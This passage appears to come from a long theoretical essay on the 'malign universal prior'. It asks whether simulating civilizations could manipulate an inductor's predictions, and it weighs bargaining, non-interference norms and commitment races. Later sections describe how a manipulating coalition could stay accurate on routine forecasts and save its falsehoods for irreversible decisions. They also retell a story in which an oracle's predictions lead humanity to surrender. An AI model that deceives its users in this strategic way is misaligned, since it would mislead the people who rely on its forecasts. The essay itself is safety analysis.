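In 2018, a critic who posts as X4vier argued that competition could remove the motive for manipulation. The manipulators would have to simulate all kinds of universes to find their targets, and they would gain only a small influence because many civilizations in similar universes would be competing for opposite goals. X4vier thought there was a good chance that they would instead use their computing power for something else they valued, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

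Christiano replied that this could not protect the target. If few civilizations manipulated the prior, each one that did would have great influence, so others would have a reason to join. They would stop joining when the returns became too low, but by then manipulators would have a large majority of the weight. X4vier accepted the argument.

A small model makes the reply more precise. Give the intended model a weight of 1 and each manipulator's program a weight of *w*. Influence is worth *V* to each manipulator, and an attempt costs *C*. If *n* civilizations make the attempt, each has a share of $w/(1+nw)$. They keep joining until this share is worth only *C*, at which point the intended model's share is

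$$\frac{1}{1+nw}=\frac{C}{Vw}$$

For example, suppose the manipulators' programs are exactly as long as the intended model, so *w* is 1, and influence is worth 1,000 times the resources an attempt takes. Then 999 civilizations make the attempt, and each gains just enough to make up for the resources it used. X4vier was right that an individual manipulator has almost nothing to gain overall, but the intended model has only 0.1% of the weight.

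Christiano's argument fails if the manipulators' programs are much longer than the intended model. If *w* were 1/2,000 in the same example, even a lone manipulator would expect influence worth only half the cost of the attempt, so nobody would try. Rivalry therefore doesn't decide whether manipulation is worthwhile, which still depends on the relative lengths of the programs and the ratio of *V* to *C*.

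Xu considers the related objection that the manipulators' influence might cancel out, since for every civilization pushing a decision one way, another may push it the other way. If they all expected this, none would try. He replies that weight in the prior falls exponentially with program length, so the simplest universe may dominate a given version of the prior. Civilizations with different values may also care about different decisions, so few would compete to influence the same one.

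Wei Dai, whose argument about replicas Wyeth quotes, also expects different simulators to try to influence the target's predictions in different directions. He adds that the target would then have strong reasons to work out the distribution of these influences rather than assume that they cancel out. Rivalry would thus burden the target further, since it would have to study many interfering civilizations before it could use its own predictions.

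### Taking turns

Xu thinks 100 equally influential universes could benefit even if they always had different preferences about a decision. Each could exert influence with a probability of 1%, and so get a hundredth of the resources on average. If the resources were vast, this might be worthwhile. He expects nobody to defect, for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if its choice determined what everyone who reasons the same way does.

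The lottery would be rather wasteful if each civilization drew separately for each decision. Nobody would act on about 37% of the decisions, exactly one civilization would act on another 37%, and two or more would clash over the remaining 26%. If clashing influences cancel, each civilization would get its way in 0.37% of the decisions. No other shared probability would do better.

A shared rule would avoid both the clashes and the missed decisions. For instance, the civilizations could read a target's data as a number, divide it by 100 and use the remainder to determine whose turn it is. Each would then control 1% of the decisions. But this requires all 100 to have the same list of members in the same order, although none has met another.

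A lottery that uses real chance would not let the civilizations take turns. A program that simulates a universe with real chance has to read the outcomes of chance events from its input, so the prior includes versions of the universe in which the civilization's coin came up "act" and versions in which it came up "don't act". A target would face the acting versions of all 100 universes at once, each with 1% of its former weight. The civilizations would use 99% fewer resources, but their influences would still cancel. To take turns, they need something like the shared rule, which gives the same answer in every version.

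A civilization that defects from the scheme by acting on every decision is unopposed in about 37% of them, 100 times as many as if it had followed the scheme. Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on what its choice indicates about the others' choices. Suppose that the others all follow the scheme if this civilization does, and that each has some probability of defecting if it defects. If the others decide independently, a probability of about 4.5% each is enough to make defecting not worthwhile, because all 99 are then very unlikely to keep to the scheme. But if the others either all defect or all keep to the scheme, defecting is worthwhile unless the probability that they all defect is above 99%. Xu's appeal to functional decision theory is therefore strongest when there are many parties that reason somewhat alike and decide separately.

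### Early bargains

In 2018, Christiano went further than turn-taking and said he would expect civilizations to agree to use their influence to serve compromise values, which he acknowledged was a minority view. In his 2021 story, the civilization concludes that manipulators have a large structural advantage over honest programs, so most of its competition comes from other manipulators. He thought it reasonably likely that manipulators would bargain early in their history to avoid wasting resources, in which case they would use only enough to dominate the prior together.

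A larger advantage would let the manipulators make the attempt with lower probability and still outweigh the intended model. In the earlier example with invented program lengths, their lead was at least 23 bits. They could make the attempt 8,192 times less likely, reducing that lead by 13 bits, and still outweigh the intended model by about 1,000 to 1. If their lead were only 3 bits, as it was when the target chose its version of the prior at random, they would have almost no room to do this.

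A bargain can also be worthwhile when the contest wastes little. Suppose one civilization has most influence over targets whose prior is based on Turing machines, while another has most influence over targets that use a different model of computation. They don't need to compete, but each may care what happens to the other's targets. Both can gain if each gives some weight to the other's values when steering its own targets, as in ECL when civilizations can help each other at little sacrifice.

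Such cooperation could weaken the defence in which a target chooses its version of the prior at random. Xu notes that this defence assumes the influencing universes cannot coordinate. A random choice has only a small chance of favouring any one civilization's universe, so a civilization acting alone may not bother. If all of them have agreed to push for compromise values, each has a reason to try, because its values benefit no matter which universe the choice favours. The agreement restores their motive to act, but not the part of the anthropic update that the random choice removes.

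Parties who bargain early can settle terms before they know who is stronger. Early bargains also save more, since a bargain cannot recover resources already spent. But Christiano's civilization learns about its rivals through an immense research project. If it bargains before the project, it has to guess who the other parties are and what they want, and if it waits until afterwards, it has already spent the resources for the research, which may take more than any other part of the plan.

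### Whether manipulators can predict one another

Wyeth doubts that manipulators could easily coordinate. They live in computable universes and have no oracle for the universal prior, so they may struggle to reason about each other. To know how much influence a rival has, each civilization needs to know the rival's weight relative to all the other programs that fit the target's data, including those that contain the civilization itself.

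One reply to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that such limits matter little because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. Manipulators only need to predict more efficiently than the inductor they want to exploit.

A civilization can be a more efficient predictor than its target, and that may be enough for manipulation. It isn't enough for a bargain, because acausal trade requires each party to predict the other, and two civilizations can't each be the more efficient predictor. If one can predict far better, it may learn exactly what the other will do while the other has to guess. The weaker party then can't easily check the stronger party's promise, though the stronger can easily check the weaker's.

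The problem may be smaller if a civilization has only a few rivals that matter, which is possible because those with much longer programs have hardly any influence. The parties could also reduce it by following rules so simple that predicting them requires no simulation, as with the division by 100, but they would still have to predict which simple rule the others had picked. The Nash bargaining solution is one candidate, though some parties might still do better on their own.

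### Who joins and who stays out

A pact to stop wasting resources on the contest helps its members only if nearly every manipulator joins. Suppose that some of the 100 manipulators form a bloc that competes as a single contestant and shares its gains equally. If only two join, the bloc faces 98 others and keeps *V*/9,801. Each of the two gets about half of what it would have kept alone, because the others take up most of the influence that the bloc stops competing for. The members do better than in the open contest only if the bloc has at least 91 members.

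The last few have a strong reason to stay out. If 99 join and one doesn't, the contest has two sides, and each keeps 0.25*V*. The outsider gets 25 times the 0.01*V* it would have received as a member, while each member gets about 0.0025*V*. If a second member leaves, each outsider gets 0.11*V* and each remaining member about 0.001*V*. In this model, if the others' choices stay the same, an outsider never gains by joining a bloc of any size.

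The bloc has some protection if a full attempt takes very few resources, because all its members can then act at full strength. An outsider that cannot increase its own weight would get only 1% of the influence. The pact is therefore easiest to defend when full attempts would waste little.

Power also affects who wants to cooperate. A commenter on *acausal normalcy*, a post about cooperation between distant civilizations, suggests that a powerless party will gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed. A party that knows it is more powerful than every other probably has no interest in cooperating. A civilization trying to influence the universal prior might believe it is that powerful if its universe had by far the shortest description on the targets' computers. It could then ignore its rivals' influence over those targets. It would still have a reason to bargain if it cared about targets that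 used other versions of the prior, or if it wanted something that a weaker civilization could make in its own universe.

Xu points out that manipulators who take over a target's universe can use it to influence the prior again and take over more universes. He thinks this effect may be very strong, or it may be negligible because the added universes have longer descriptions and therefore little weight. If it is strong, a civilization that expects to win early has less reason to share, and the others have more reason to settle before anyone wins.

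Manipulators who agree on terms cannot check whether the others keep to them, so a party that secretly returns to full spending in the contest takes influence from the rest. Each party has to predict which others will cheat, as causal decision theorists would, and exclude them. The remaining parties can keep the agreement if they treat their own restraint as evidence that the others will show restraint too, or if they committed themselves before learning how much they could gain by breaking it.

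## Whether mutual non-interference could hold

Civilizations would leave each other's inductors alone if nobody relied on the universal prior for important decisions, because manipulators would have no targets. Non-interference would also hold if every civilization able to manipulate others chose not to.

### If nobody trusts the prior

If other civilizations reason as we do, they may all come to distrust the prior, as Xu suggests. But if nobody manipulates the prior, each civilization would gain by using it again. Suppose an unmanipulated prediction gains a civilization 1 unit, while a manipulated one loses it 50. Using the prior is then worthwhile if the chance of manipulation is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. Suppose also that if every civilization used the prior, manipulating it would be worth 1,000 times the resources an attempt takes. Manipulation is then worthwhile if more than one civilization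 in 1,000 uses the prior. If everyone responds only to these incentives, about one civilization in 1,000 will use the prior, and manipulators will control about 2% of its predictions.

The prior will fall out of use completely only if each civilization treats its own choice as evidence about the others' choices, as in ECL. A civilization that thinks "the others have stopped, so I can safely start" must expect the others to think the same.

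Xu makes an exception for a civilization with so much computing power that it relies on the prior before seeing the danger. Half a century passed between Solomonoff's paper and Christiano's warning, and in that time humans could not run anything close to the ideal rule.

A civilization without such a delay would be an excellent target, and we can't infer from our own caution that it would be cautious too. One unwary civilization in a billion would be enough to justify an attempt at manipulation if influence over everyone's decisions were worth a billion times the resources the attempt takes.

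Other civilizations might know the danger and use the prior anyway, because they cannot coordinate to avoid it or because they are desperate. Xu mentions Christiano's suggestion that humanity could, as a last resort, use the prior to construct the goals that would control its entire future. Manipulators would care a great deal about such a decision.

Giving up Solomonoff's formula might not protect a civilization either. Kosoy attributes the danger partly to the preference for simple explanations, which a civilization needs in order to predict well, so speed priors and neural networks could have the same weakness. If she is right, non-interference depends mainly on those who could interfere choosing not to.

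### When restraint pays

Suppose a civilization could gain *g* by manipulating others and would lose *L* if others manipulated it. Let *d* be the amount by which its own restraint raises the probability that similar civilizations hold back too. Restraint is worthwhile if

$$dL>g$$

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 50, abstaining is better only if *d* is more than 0.02. For example, suppose the others abstain with probability 35% if this civilization does and 30% if it doesn't. Its expected loss is then 32.5 if it abstains and 34 if it manipulates (a loss of 35 minus the gain of 1).

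By the same condition, a player in Hofstadter's twenty-player game should give if doing so raises the others' probability of giving by more than 13 percentage points. In the example above, a much weaker correlation is enough to deter manipulation because the possible loss is so much larger than the gain.

The condition for mutual non-interference is harder to meet when many civilizations could manipulate the same target. In ECL, each additional cooperator adds some benefit, but here a few civilizations that still manipulate the target may do nearly all the damage, because they gain the influence the others gave up.

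Suppose 1,000 civilizations could each control a target's prediction, and they decide independently. If one civilization's restraint raises the probability that each of the others abstains from 90% to 99%, the chance that they all abstain rises from almost zero to only about 0.004%. With *L* = 50, this reduces the expected loss by 0.002 units, far less than *g*. But if the probability rises from 99% to 99.9%, the chance that they all abstain rises to about 37%, which reduces the expected loss by 18 units. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if almost every civilization is already very likely to abstain.

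Partial restraint does more good if each manipulator is weak. Suppose each one's program has a thousandth of the weight of the intended model. Together, 1,000 manipulators would have half the total weight, but 100 would have only about 9%. The condition is then easier to meet, although the target was also in less danger to begin with.

### A civilization that has outgrown the danger

A civilization that can manipulate others is probably old and powerful. It may have made the decisions most vulnerable to manipulation long ago and know that nobody interfered with them. Its restraint would still be evidence that other mature civilizations hold back, but their restraint would protect younger civilizations rather than itself. If it reasons evidentially and cares only about its own future, its *L* is zero, so it manipulates. It is in the same position as Alice after she saw her copy's $3.

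An updateless civilization follows the policy it would have chosen when it was young. Suppose only one young civilization in ten ever becomes able to manipulate others. A young civilization then counts only a tenth of the gain from manipulation, since it may never get the chance, but the full loss of 50. Restraint is the better policy if *d* is above 0.002, a tenth of the earlier threshold.

Concern for younger civilizations could also help sustain non-interference. If the mature civilization weighs their losses a tenth as much as its own, *L* is 5 and *d* must be above 0.2. If it cares that much about the particular target it could manipulate, it has a reason to abstain even without any correlation, because it would gain 1 and count the target's loss as 5. But another civilization may manipulate the target instead.

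Bostrom (2024) sees a similar difficulty in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft about norms that the most powerful civilizations might share. Some selfish reasons for following norms depend on uncertainty about one's own position, so a civilization may lose them as it becomes better informed. He compares them to the selfish reasons people have to choose fair rules behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their place in society.

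The uncertainty may last longer for some kinds of interference. Oesterheld similarly argues that if being in a simulation is bad, you should avoid creating one. A civilization that creates unpleasant simulations has evidence that others do too, and it may be in one of theirs. Even a very old civilization may be unable to rule this out. So whether or not it is updateless, it has an evidential reason to avoid building replicas of a target's world, which the manipulators do in Wei Dai's version of the argument. This reason doesn't apply to writing data into an output channel without building replicas.

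### Norms that strangers could share

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2023 that civilizations would do better to work out norms that nearly all of them could endorse than to look for individual trading partners. He thinks they should mostly use proofs or arguments about each other rather than simulations, because simulating each other risks an endless regress.

Critch recommends a result called Payor's lemma, which shows how such a proof can avoid the regress. Let *x* be the statement "all of us abstain", and let $\Box x$ mean that *x* is provable. Suppose each civilization abstains if it can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. Together, their policies guarantee that

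$$\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x$$

The rest takes only a few steps:

1. If *x* is true, then "if *x* is provable, *x* is true" is also true.
2. A proof of *x* would therefore yield a proof of that conditional, so $\Box x\to\Box(\Box x\to x)$.
3. Combining this with the policies gives $\Box x\to x$.
4. Since step 3 is itself proved, $\Box(\Box x\to x)$ holds.
5. The policies then guarantee *x*, so all of them abstain.

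Each civilization must know the others' exact policies and accept the same rules of proof, though none has to simulate another. The statement must also name the right members. If *x* includes one civilization that will manipulate regardless, the proof fails and gives the others no reason to abstain. A reviewer of Critch's argument objected that searching for such proofs is intractable and that nobody knows how to extend the method far beyond simple games.

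Critch expects many of the shared norms to concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Very different minds can easily pick out a boundary, so each can expect others to think of the same rule. Critch suggests that if someone lets you affect their beliefs, you should give them true and helpful ones. He also thinks civilizations should get consent before sending copies of themselves into another's surroundings. Prior manipulation would usually break the rule about beliefs, and manipulators who got a target to recreate them would break the rule about copies.

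Most civilizations plausibly want others to respect their boundaries, but it is much less clear that they would all respect everyone else's. The reviewer pointed out that humans may not be advanced enough to count as members. Humans might even count as defectors because of how they treat animals. Critch himself says that humans often break such norms, and he doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey them.

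Another commenter asked why civilizations would settle on norms when they could combine their values into one compromise. Critch answered that merging values is risky if one party has deliberately exaggerated its preferences, so the parties first need rules about when and how much to merge. The choice between norms and a compromise matters for the targets of manipulation because parties to a compromise might protect one another and still manipulate everyone else.

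Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, which might be distant civilizations, simulators or gods. They might develop similar values as they mature, or coordinate by predicting one another. He allows that they might instead be in conflict, but even two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

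Bostrom also suggests that a powerful host might hold back out of respect for others' autonomy. Parents might likewise refuse to inject their child with a serum that guaranteed the child would choose to take over the family farm, even if it were legal and they hoped for that choice. But his host might still influence others by rewarding them in places it controls if it predicts that they behave as it wishes. A norm like this could forbid deceiving an inductor and still allow bargaining.

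*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critical response to Bostrom, defines a norm as a standard that several parties expect one another to meet and that they maintain through reciprocal enforcement or restraint. A rule maintained only by the stronger party's power is domination. By this definition, a young civilization might not share a norm with its potential manipulators, since it cannot enforce anything against them and has no power over them that it could refrain from using. The response also considers correlation the most speculative route to shared norms, because very different civilizations may follow different decision theories and predict one another badly.

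Some civilizations may leave others alone even without a norm against interference. They might, for example, merge into their environment, hide for fear of attack, or sleep until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. The futurist John Smart speculates that advanced civilizations avoid sending messages because these would make the recipients develop along similar lines. But such restraint protects a target only if no civilization that does interfere can reach it.

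A civilization may also fail to restrain its own members. The response cites Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who suggest that splinter groups could launch space colonies once this takes few enough resources, even if most of their society opposes expansion. A splinter group could likewise take control of an output channel if someone had already done the research. A civilization that wants to abstain must therefore prevent its members from manipulating others, perhaps for billions of years.

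### Committing first

A civilization that has decided to respect others may still face threats from those that haven't. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents who choose solely by expected consequences give in to credible threats, and make threats whenever they expect others to give in. In Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, even if it hasn't thought enough to commit wisely.

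Agents in separate universes can still race to commit, even though events in those universes have no common order in time. The race depends on what each agent has learned about the others when it chooses. If B works out that A has committed to interfere with anyone who refuses its terms, B may give in. A also wants to settle its own policy before it learns too much about B's.

Commitments to punish interference can be just as dangerous if the parties define it differently. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, one agent treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while another uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained. Suppose A and B divide 10 units and B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each 5, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 6⅔ and B 3⅓. If A insists on 6⅔ and B on 5, their demands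 add up to more than 10, and each regards the other as a bully. Civilizations could also disagree about whether studying a simulation of someone counts as interference.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that sensible agents can remove the reward for such commitments. Suppose two people can divide $10 only if they agree, and one demands $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. Similarly, a civilization seeking mutual non-interference would give in to pressure rarely enough that nobody gained by applying it.

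The rule makes it unprofitable to deliberately demand more than a fair share. But if the person demanding $6 sincerely thinks that is fair, the two will still fail to agree about one time in six. Kokotajlo hoped, but was not confident, that advanced agents would handle the problem well. Another commenter, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general theory of choice.

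*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) originally proposed that an agent could resist another's influence by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. An April 2025 update reports a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still suggests that the method might keep slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

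Even if a civilization can protect itself by staying ignorant of others' commitments, that ignorance conflicts with some ways of supporting non-interference. Proofs like Critch's require each civilization to know the others' policies, and in learning them it might find a commitment it has to give in to. ECL requires only the general belief that similar civilizations exist and reason similarly, so a civilization that wants to avoid the race may do better to base its restraint on correlation.

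### Violations that nobody observes

On Earth, states and neighbours often keep agreements because someone would notice a breach. The user of a manipulated inductor may not notice a problem until the damage is irreversible, and nobody in another universe, including the manipulators, can see what happened. According to the response to Bostrom, checking is hard even for neighbours in a single universe, who may be able to verify only what happens at the edge of each other's territory.

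Reputation and retaliation would therefore have to work through prediction. Suppose other civilizations refuse to trade with anyone they predict will manipulate, as in the embargoes that Critch suggests, and that they predict correctly with probability *r*. If trade is worth *T* to a potential manipulator, the embargo deters it when

$$(2r-1)\,T>g$$

With *g* = 1 and predictions that are right 60% of the time, *T* must be more than 5. The embargo doesn't require anyone to observe the violation, and withholding trade does not itself interfere with anyone's inductor. But the embargo has no effect on a civilization that expects no trade, and the civilizations most able to manipulate others may be the hardest to predict.

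A civilization may also obey a rule without fearing discovery. Bostrom compares humanity to a new immigrant, who may have a moral reason to obey the law even when violations would go undetected and the law seems mildly harmful. This is a good reason for civilizations that already care about morality in this way, but for others, restraint depends on correlation or prediction.

### Civilizations that want to interfere

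Only civilizations that care about other universes have a motive to manipulate, and the same concern may make non-interference unattractive to them. A civilization that sees terrible suffering in a target's future may regard leaving it alone as cruel. It might falsify a prediction to prevent a war and believe the target would thank it. Under Critch's rule, the message should be true as well as helpful, but a civilization that puts preventing suffering first would not accept that restriction.

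In Christiano's story, told in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, the civilization wants to affect a world that may matter more than its own. It takes the simplicity of its physics as a clue that it exists inside someone else's calculation of the prior, and so becomes more interested in reaching the universe where that calculation takes place. Leaving inductors alone would mean giving up its only influence over what it may consider the more important world.

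Xu speculates that some civilizations might value accurate prediction for its own sake. They would have a reason to predict even unimportant decisions, and perhaps to make the target's universe more predictable. An agreement that protected only important decisions would not stop them. Xu warns that guesses about the preferences of simulated beings are likely to be wrong. This preference is fairly exotic, and it is easier to believe that some civilizations have it than that many do.

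The decision also depends on how quickly a civilization's wants are satisfied. Bostrom observes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A civilization with these preferences gains little from extra influence and has a great deal to lose, so its *g* is small compared with its *L*. A civilization that values resources in proportion to their quantity is indifferent between the two options and may gain much more from manipulating others. If its program is short enough, one such civilization could do most of the damage that the others had agreed to avoid.

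The others could respond by writing true predictions into their own output channels. This would give the target better information if those predictions had enough weight to compete with the manipulator's. It would be consistent with Critch's rule about beliefs, but the others would have to do most of the research that manipulators do and trust one another not to add a false prediction at the end.

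## What an inductor would predict after the manipulators had bargained

An inductor's forecast is a weighted average of the probabilities that the programs matching the data so far assign to the next event. Each program's weight in the average is its share of the remaining weight. When manipulators strike a bargain, they change their programs' output, which shifts the average.

Suppose a target must choose between options A and B, and uses its inductor to estimate how likely each is to turn out well. The intended model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.4, but it has only 0.1 of the weight. Programs containing manipulators have the other 0.9.

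| What the manipulators do | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the target alone | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |
| Half push every answer to 1 and half to 0 | 0.53 | 0.49 | A |
| All back B | 0.08 | 0.94 | B |

If the manipulators don't interfere, the inductor's forecasts match the intended model's. In the second row, the forecast for A is 0.1 × 0.8 from the intended model plus 0.45 × 1 from the manipulators who push upwards, while those who push downwards add nothing. The gap between the options shrinks from 0.40 to 0.04, but A stays ahead. In the third row, a coalition gives A no chance and B certain success, which puts B ahead.

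### Opposing influences that almost cancel

The second row would look the same if half the manipulators favoured A and half favoured B, with each side giving its own option probability 1 and the other probability 0. But B would overtake A if its supporters had more than about 52.2% of the manipulators' weight.

One commenter on Matolcsi's post about the oracle argued that an inductor could learn nothing about what simulators want, because the hypothesis that somebody is simulating us fits almost every set of values equally well. Matolcsi answered that a very capable AI with a great deal of computing power could learn something, and that any information is enough for his argument. Very little is enough in the example, where an inductor that thought 53% of the manipulators' weight favoured B would give A 0.503 and B 0.517.

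Even a perfect balance harms a target that has a third option. Say it knows from long experience that option C turns out well 60% of the time. Honest forecasts would lead it to choose A, but with A forecast at 0.53, it chooses C.

A target that knew the exact split could recover the honest probability by subtracting 0.45 and dividing by 0.1, but the division multiplies any error in the 0.45 by ten. If those pushing upwards really had 46% of the total weight and those pushing downwards had 44%, the target would see 0.54 for A and calculate an honest probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8.

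### What a coalition would back

Christiano expects manipulators to avoid this kind of wasteful contest and use their influence together to promote compromise values. If he is right, the inductor's forecast depends on how much each party cares about the decision as well as how much weight it has.

Suppose that 60% of the manipulators, by weight, want B and would gain 10 units, while the rest want A and would gain 30. If they compete, the target sees forecasts of 0.44 for A and 0.58 for B and chooses B. If they bargain, and a unit counts the same whoever gains it, they back A and compensate B's supporters in another decision. They don't have to distort the forecasts, since the honest ones already favour A. So a bargain can protect a target from a bad choice that competition would have caused, but only when the compromise happens to match the target's interests.

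Christiano also thinks the parties would use only enough resources to dominate the posterior together, meaning the weights that remain after the inductor has seen its data. They may need quite little weight to change a choice between two options. If the coalition gives one option 0 and the other 1, it flips the ranking whenever the ratio of its weight to the intended model's exceeds the gap between the two honest probabilities. Here the gap is 0.4, so the coalition needs just over two-sevenths of the weight, about 29%. Weight equal to the intended model's is enough to flip any ranking except one between certain success and certain failure.

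A coalition with odds of 9 to 1 could therefore attempt this with a ninth of the probability and still get its way. The target would then see unremarkable predictions of 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B, and could not tell from them that half the weight belonged to civilizations trying to mislead it.

Some options would suit almost any coalition. Matolcsi points out that all possible simulators have a common interest in getting the target to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value, and in what proportions, and then acts on that mixture. If B is a proposal of this kind, the manipulators may all support it without any agreement.

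### Accurate until it matters

A coalition can mislead the target only while its programs keep their weight, and they keep it by predicting well. Suppose the target chooses B because of the forecast of 0.94. If B fails, the coalition's programs lose all their weight, because they gave failure a probability of zero. If B succeeds, which has a 40% chance, their share rises to about 96%. A more careful coalition would give success a probability of 0.99 instead of 1, and would keep about 13% of the weight after a failure.

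If the honest probabilities are the true ones, the inductor's expected extra log loss over all later predictions is at most log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. Forecasting 0.94 when the truth is 0.4 uses up 1.5 bits, so the coalition can count on at most two such forecasts about events that the target will observe. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* notes that a similar limit holds for a computable inductor that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. Its total loss can exceed that of any program it considers by at most the number of bits needed to describe that program.

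With so small a budget, the coalition has good reason to answer the target's routine questions as accurately as it can and save its falsehoods for irreversible decisions that it cares about. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, drew a more optimistic conclusion from a similar guarantee in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He argued that, given enough data, the inductor predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so manipulators eventually can't distort anything without losing their influence. The guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains another ideal inductor or reacts to the inductor's own output, because such a world is not computable. Wentworth therefore blamed manipulation on the theory's poor handling of predictors that are part of the world they predict, and he expected it to disappear once that flaw was fixed.

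Christiano replied that manipulation needs only important decisions on which the target gets no feedback, and manipulators who can recognize them. He agreed that the problem would be unimportant if the target got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from its mistakes. Wentworth thought the problem depended on whether the target can tell which decision is right in every class of cases that a manipulator could recognize. If so, the target could train the inductor on examples beforehand. Christiano added that the target must also find the relevant cases beforehand, or the first one it meets may be fatal.

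The target also never learns how the option it rejected would have turned out. The coalition can forecast B honestly at 0.4 and lie only about A, giving it 0.35. The averages are then 0.395 for A and 0.4 for B, so the target chooses B. Whatever happens next, the coalition loses nothing, because its forecast for B was as good as the intended model's.

A target that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice can test such forecasts by sometimes choosing its second-ranked option. If it does so 5% of the time, each round lowers the coalition's lead by about 0.03 bits on average, and odds of 9 to 1 would fall to even after roughly a hundred rounds. The target can't run this test on a decision it makes only once.

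### A prior chosen at random

A target can also choose its version of the prior at random, so that no civilization knows beforehand whether the choice will favour it. Suppose the choice is equally likely to favour any of 1,000 civilizations, and steering the decision is worth 100 times the resources an attempt takes. A civilization acting alone then expects to gain only a tenth of the resources it would use, so it doesn't try.

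Now suppose that all 1,000 agree to steer the decision towards compromise values, and that each would gain 50 times the resources an attempt takes if they succeed. If they all make the attempt, one of them is certain to be favoured, so each uses 1 unit of resources and gains 50. The agreement restores the whole incentive that the random choice had removed.

The agreement is vulnerable to shirking. A member that quietly skips its attempt saves 1 unit and lowers the coalition's chance of success by only one in 1,000, a loss worth 0.05 units to it. A causal decision theorist would therefore skip the attempt.

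The random choice still reduces the manipulators' lead, to odds of 8 to 1 in the earlier example with invented program lengths. But they would still have 89% of the weight, almost the same as in the choice between A and B, so the target would be little safer. If their lead had been smaller, the random choice could have left the intended model with most of the weight.

### When the target's civilization belongs to the coalition

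So far the target has been an outsider whose losses don't count in the bargain. Suppose instead that its civilization is a party to the bargain. A good outcome is worth 100 units to the target, so under the honest probabilities A is worth 80 units to it and B 40. If the other parties would gain 30 units from B, the compromise favours A, and the target can trust its forecasts. If they would gain 60, the compromise favours B, and the target gives up 40 units here in return for help with something else.

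Membership therefore doesn't guarantee the target the choice it would have made for itself, but it does give the coalition a reason to tell the truth. Suppose that preparing for B's failure takes 5 units and saves 20 if B fails. A target that knows B has a 60% chance of failing will prepare, because it expects to save 12. A target that believes the forecast of a 0.94 chance that B succeeds won't prepare, and will lose 7 units on average that no one else gains. The parties would do better to give the true probability of 0.4 and let the target choose B as its side of the deal.

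This works only if the target knows about the deal. A young civilization may consult its inductor long before it understands any of this, and the coalition would then have to either leave it alone or deceive it now, intending to compensate it later. Such a civilization also has little to offer yet. Matolcsi suspects that some of our influence comes from simulations whose results matter to others because of acausal trade. He thinks the most important thing for now is to survive and show that we are a civilization worth trading with, and he recommends some extra care not to irreversibly destroy other species and cultures.

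The coalition's terms would matter most if humanity drew its goals for the entire future from the prior, which Christiano suggests as a last resort. Xu expects the result to represent some simulated universe, but adds that it might contain some fraction of human values if civilizations trade acausally and merge their values.

Suppose that a single program drawn from the prior supplies the goals, and that the intended model, with 10% of the weight, would supply human ones. Without a bargain, humans have a 10% chance of getting everything and otherwise get nothing. If every manipulator instead writes down the same compromise goals, which give human values 1% of the resources, humans get at least that much. Someone whose satisfaction is proportional to resources would gain little, since the expected share rises only from 10% to 10.9%. If satisfaction instead rises with the square root of resources,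 expected satisfaction would almost double, because 1% of the resources gives a tenth of the satisfaction of having everything.

The procedure itself doesn't put human values into the mixture. A commenter objected that drawing goals from the prior doesn't favour civilizations that trade over those that don't, and Xu agreed that his remark about trade was a separate observation. Human values would get a share only if some manipulators shared them or had a reason to serve them, and that share could be far below 1%.

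### The oracle that recommended surrender

Matolcsi's story shows how a target can be harmed without anyone lying to it. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. During a crisis with a neighbouring alien civilization, people ask it how likely the president is to approve of their decision in ten years if they go to war, and how likely if they give in to the aliens' demands. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the demands are unjust.

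The oracle reasons that a simulation containing only an oracle and its observations takes few resources to run. Civilizations that want to influence real oracles might run millions of them, so it is probably in one. Human values look unusual among civilizations, while the hostile aliens' values look more common, so the simulators would probably prefer the aliens to win. They would therefore show the oracle a president who approves after a surrender and disapproves after a war. The oracle predicts these reactions, and humanity surrenders as a result.

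A farmer whose planet the aliens now control protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed, but its only evidence that he does is the one sentence it received from him. Both are reasoning sensibly from different evidence, so the oracle's probabilities aren't right for the people relying on it.

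Matolcsi thinks getting the oracle to share their probabilities wouldn't be enough, because simulating the whole Earth would still take few resources compared with the gain from steering the future of a universe. He thinks the main mistake was asking for a probability, when people care about the probability weighted by the stakes. The decision about the war affects a large part of the universe in the real world, but in a simulation it affects only the few resources the simulators have provided.

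In the choice between A and B, suppose the manipulators' 0.9 of the weight belongs to simulations in which B succeeds and A fails, and the decision there controls a thousandth of what it controls in the real world. A is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and B is worth 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0409. The target should choose A, even though the unweighted forecast gives B a 0.94 chance of success. If the manipulators only write data into an output channel and simulate nobody who acts on the forecast, their weight adds nothing to either value, and A is worth twice as much as B.

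B is the better choice once the simulated decision controls more than about 4.4% of what the real one controls. If the manipulators really set aside that much, the offer is fair and the target can reasonably accept it.

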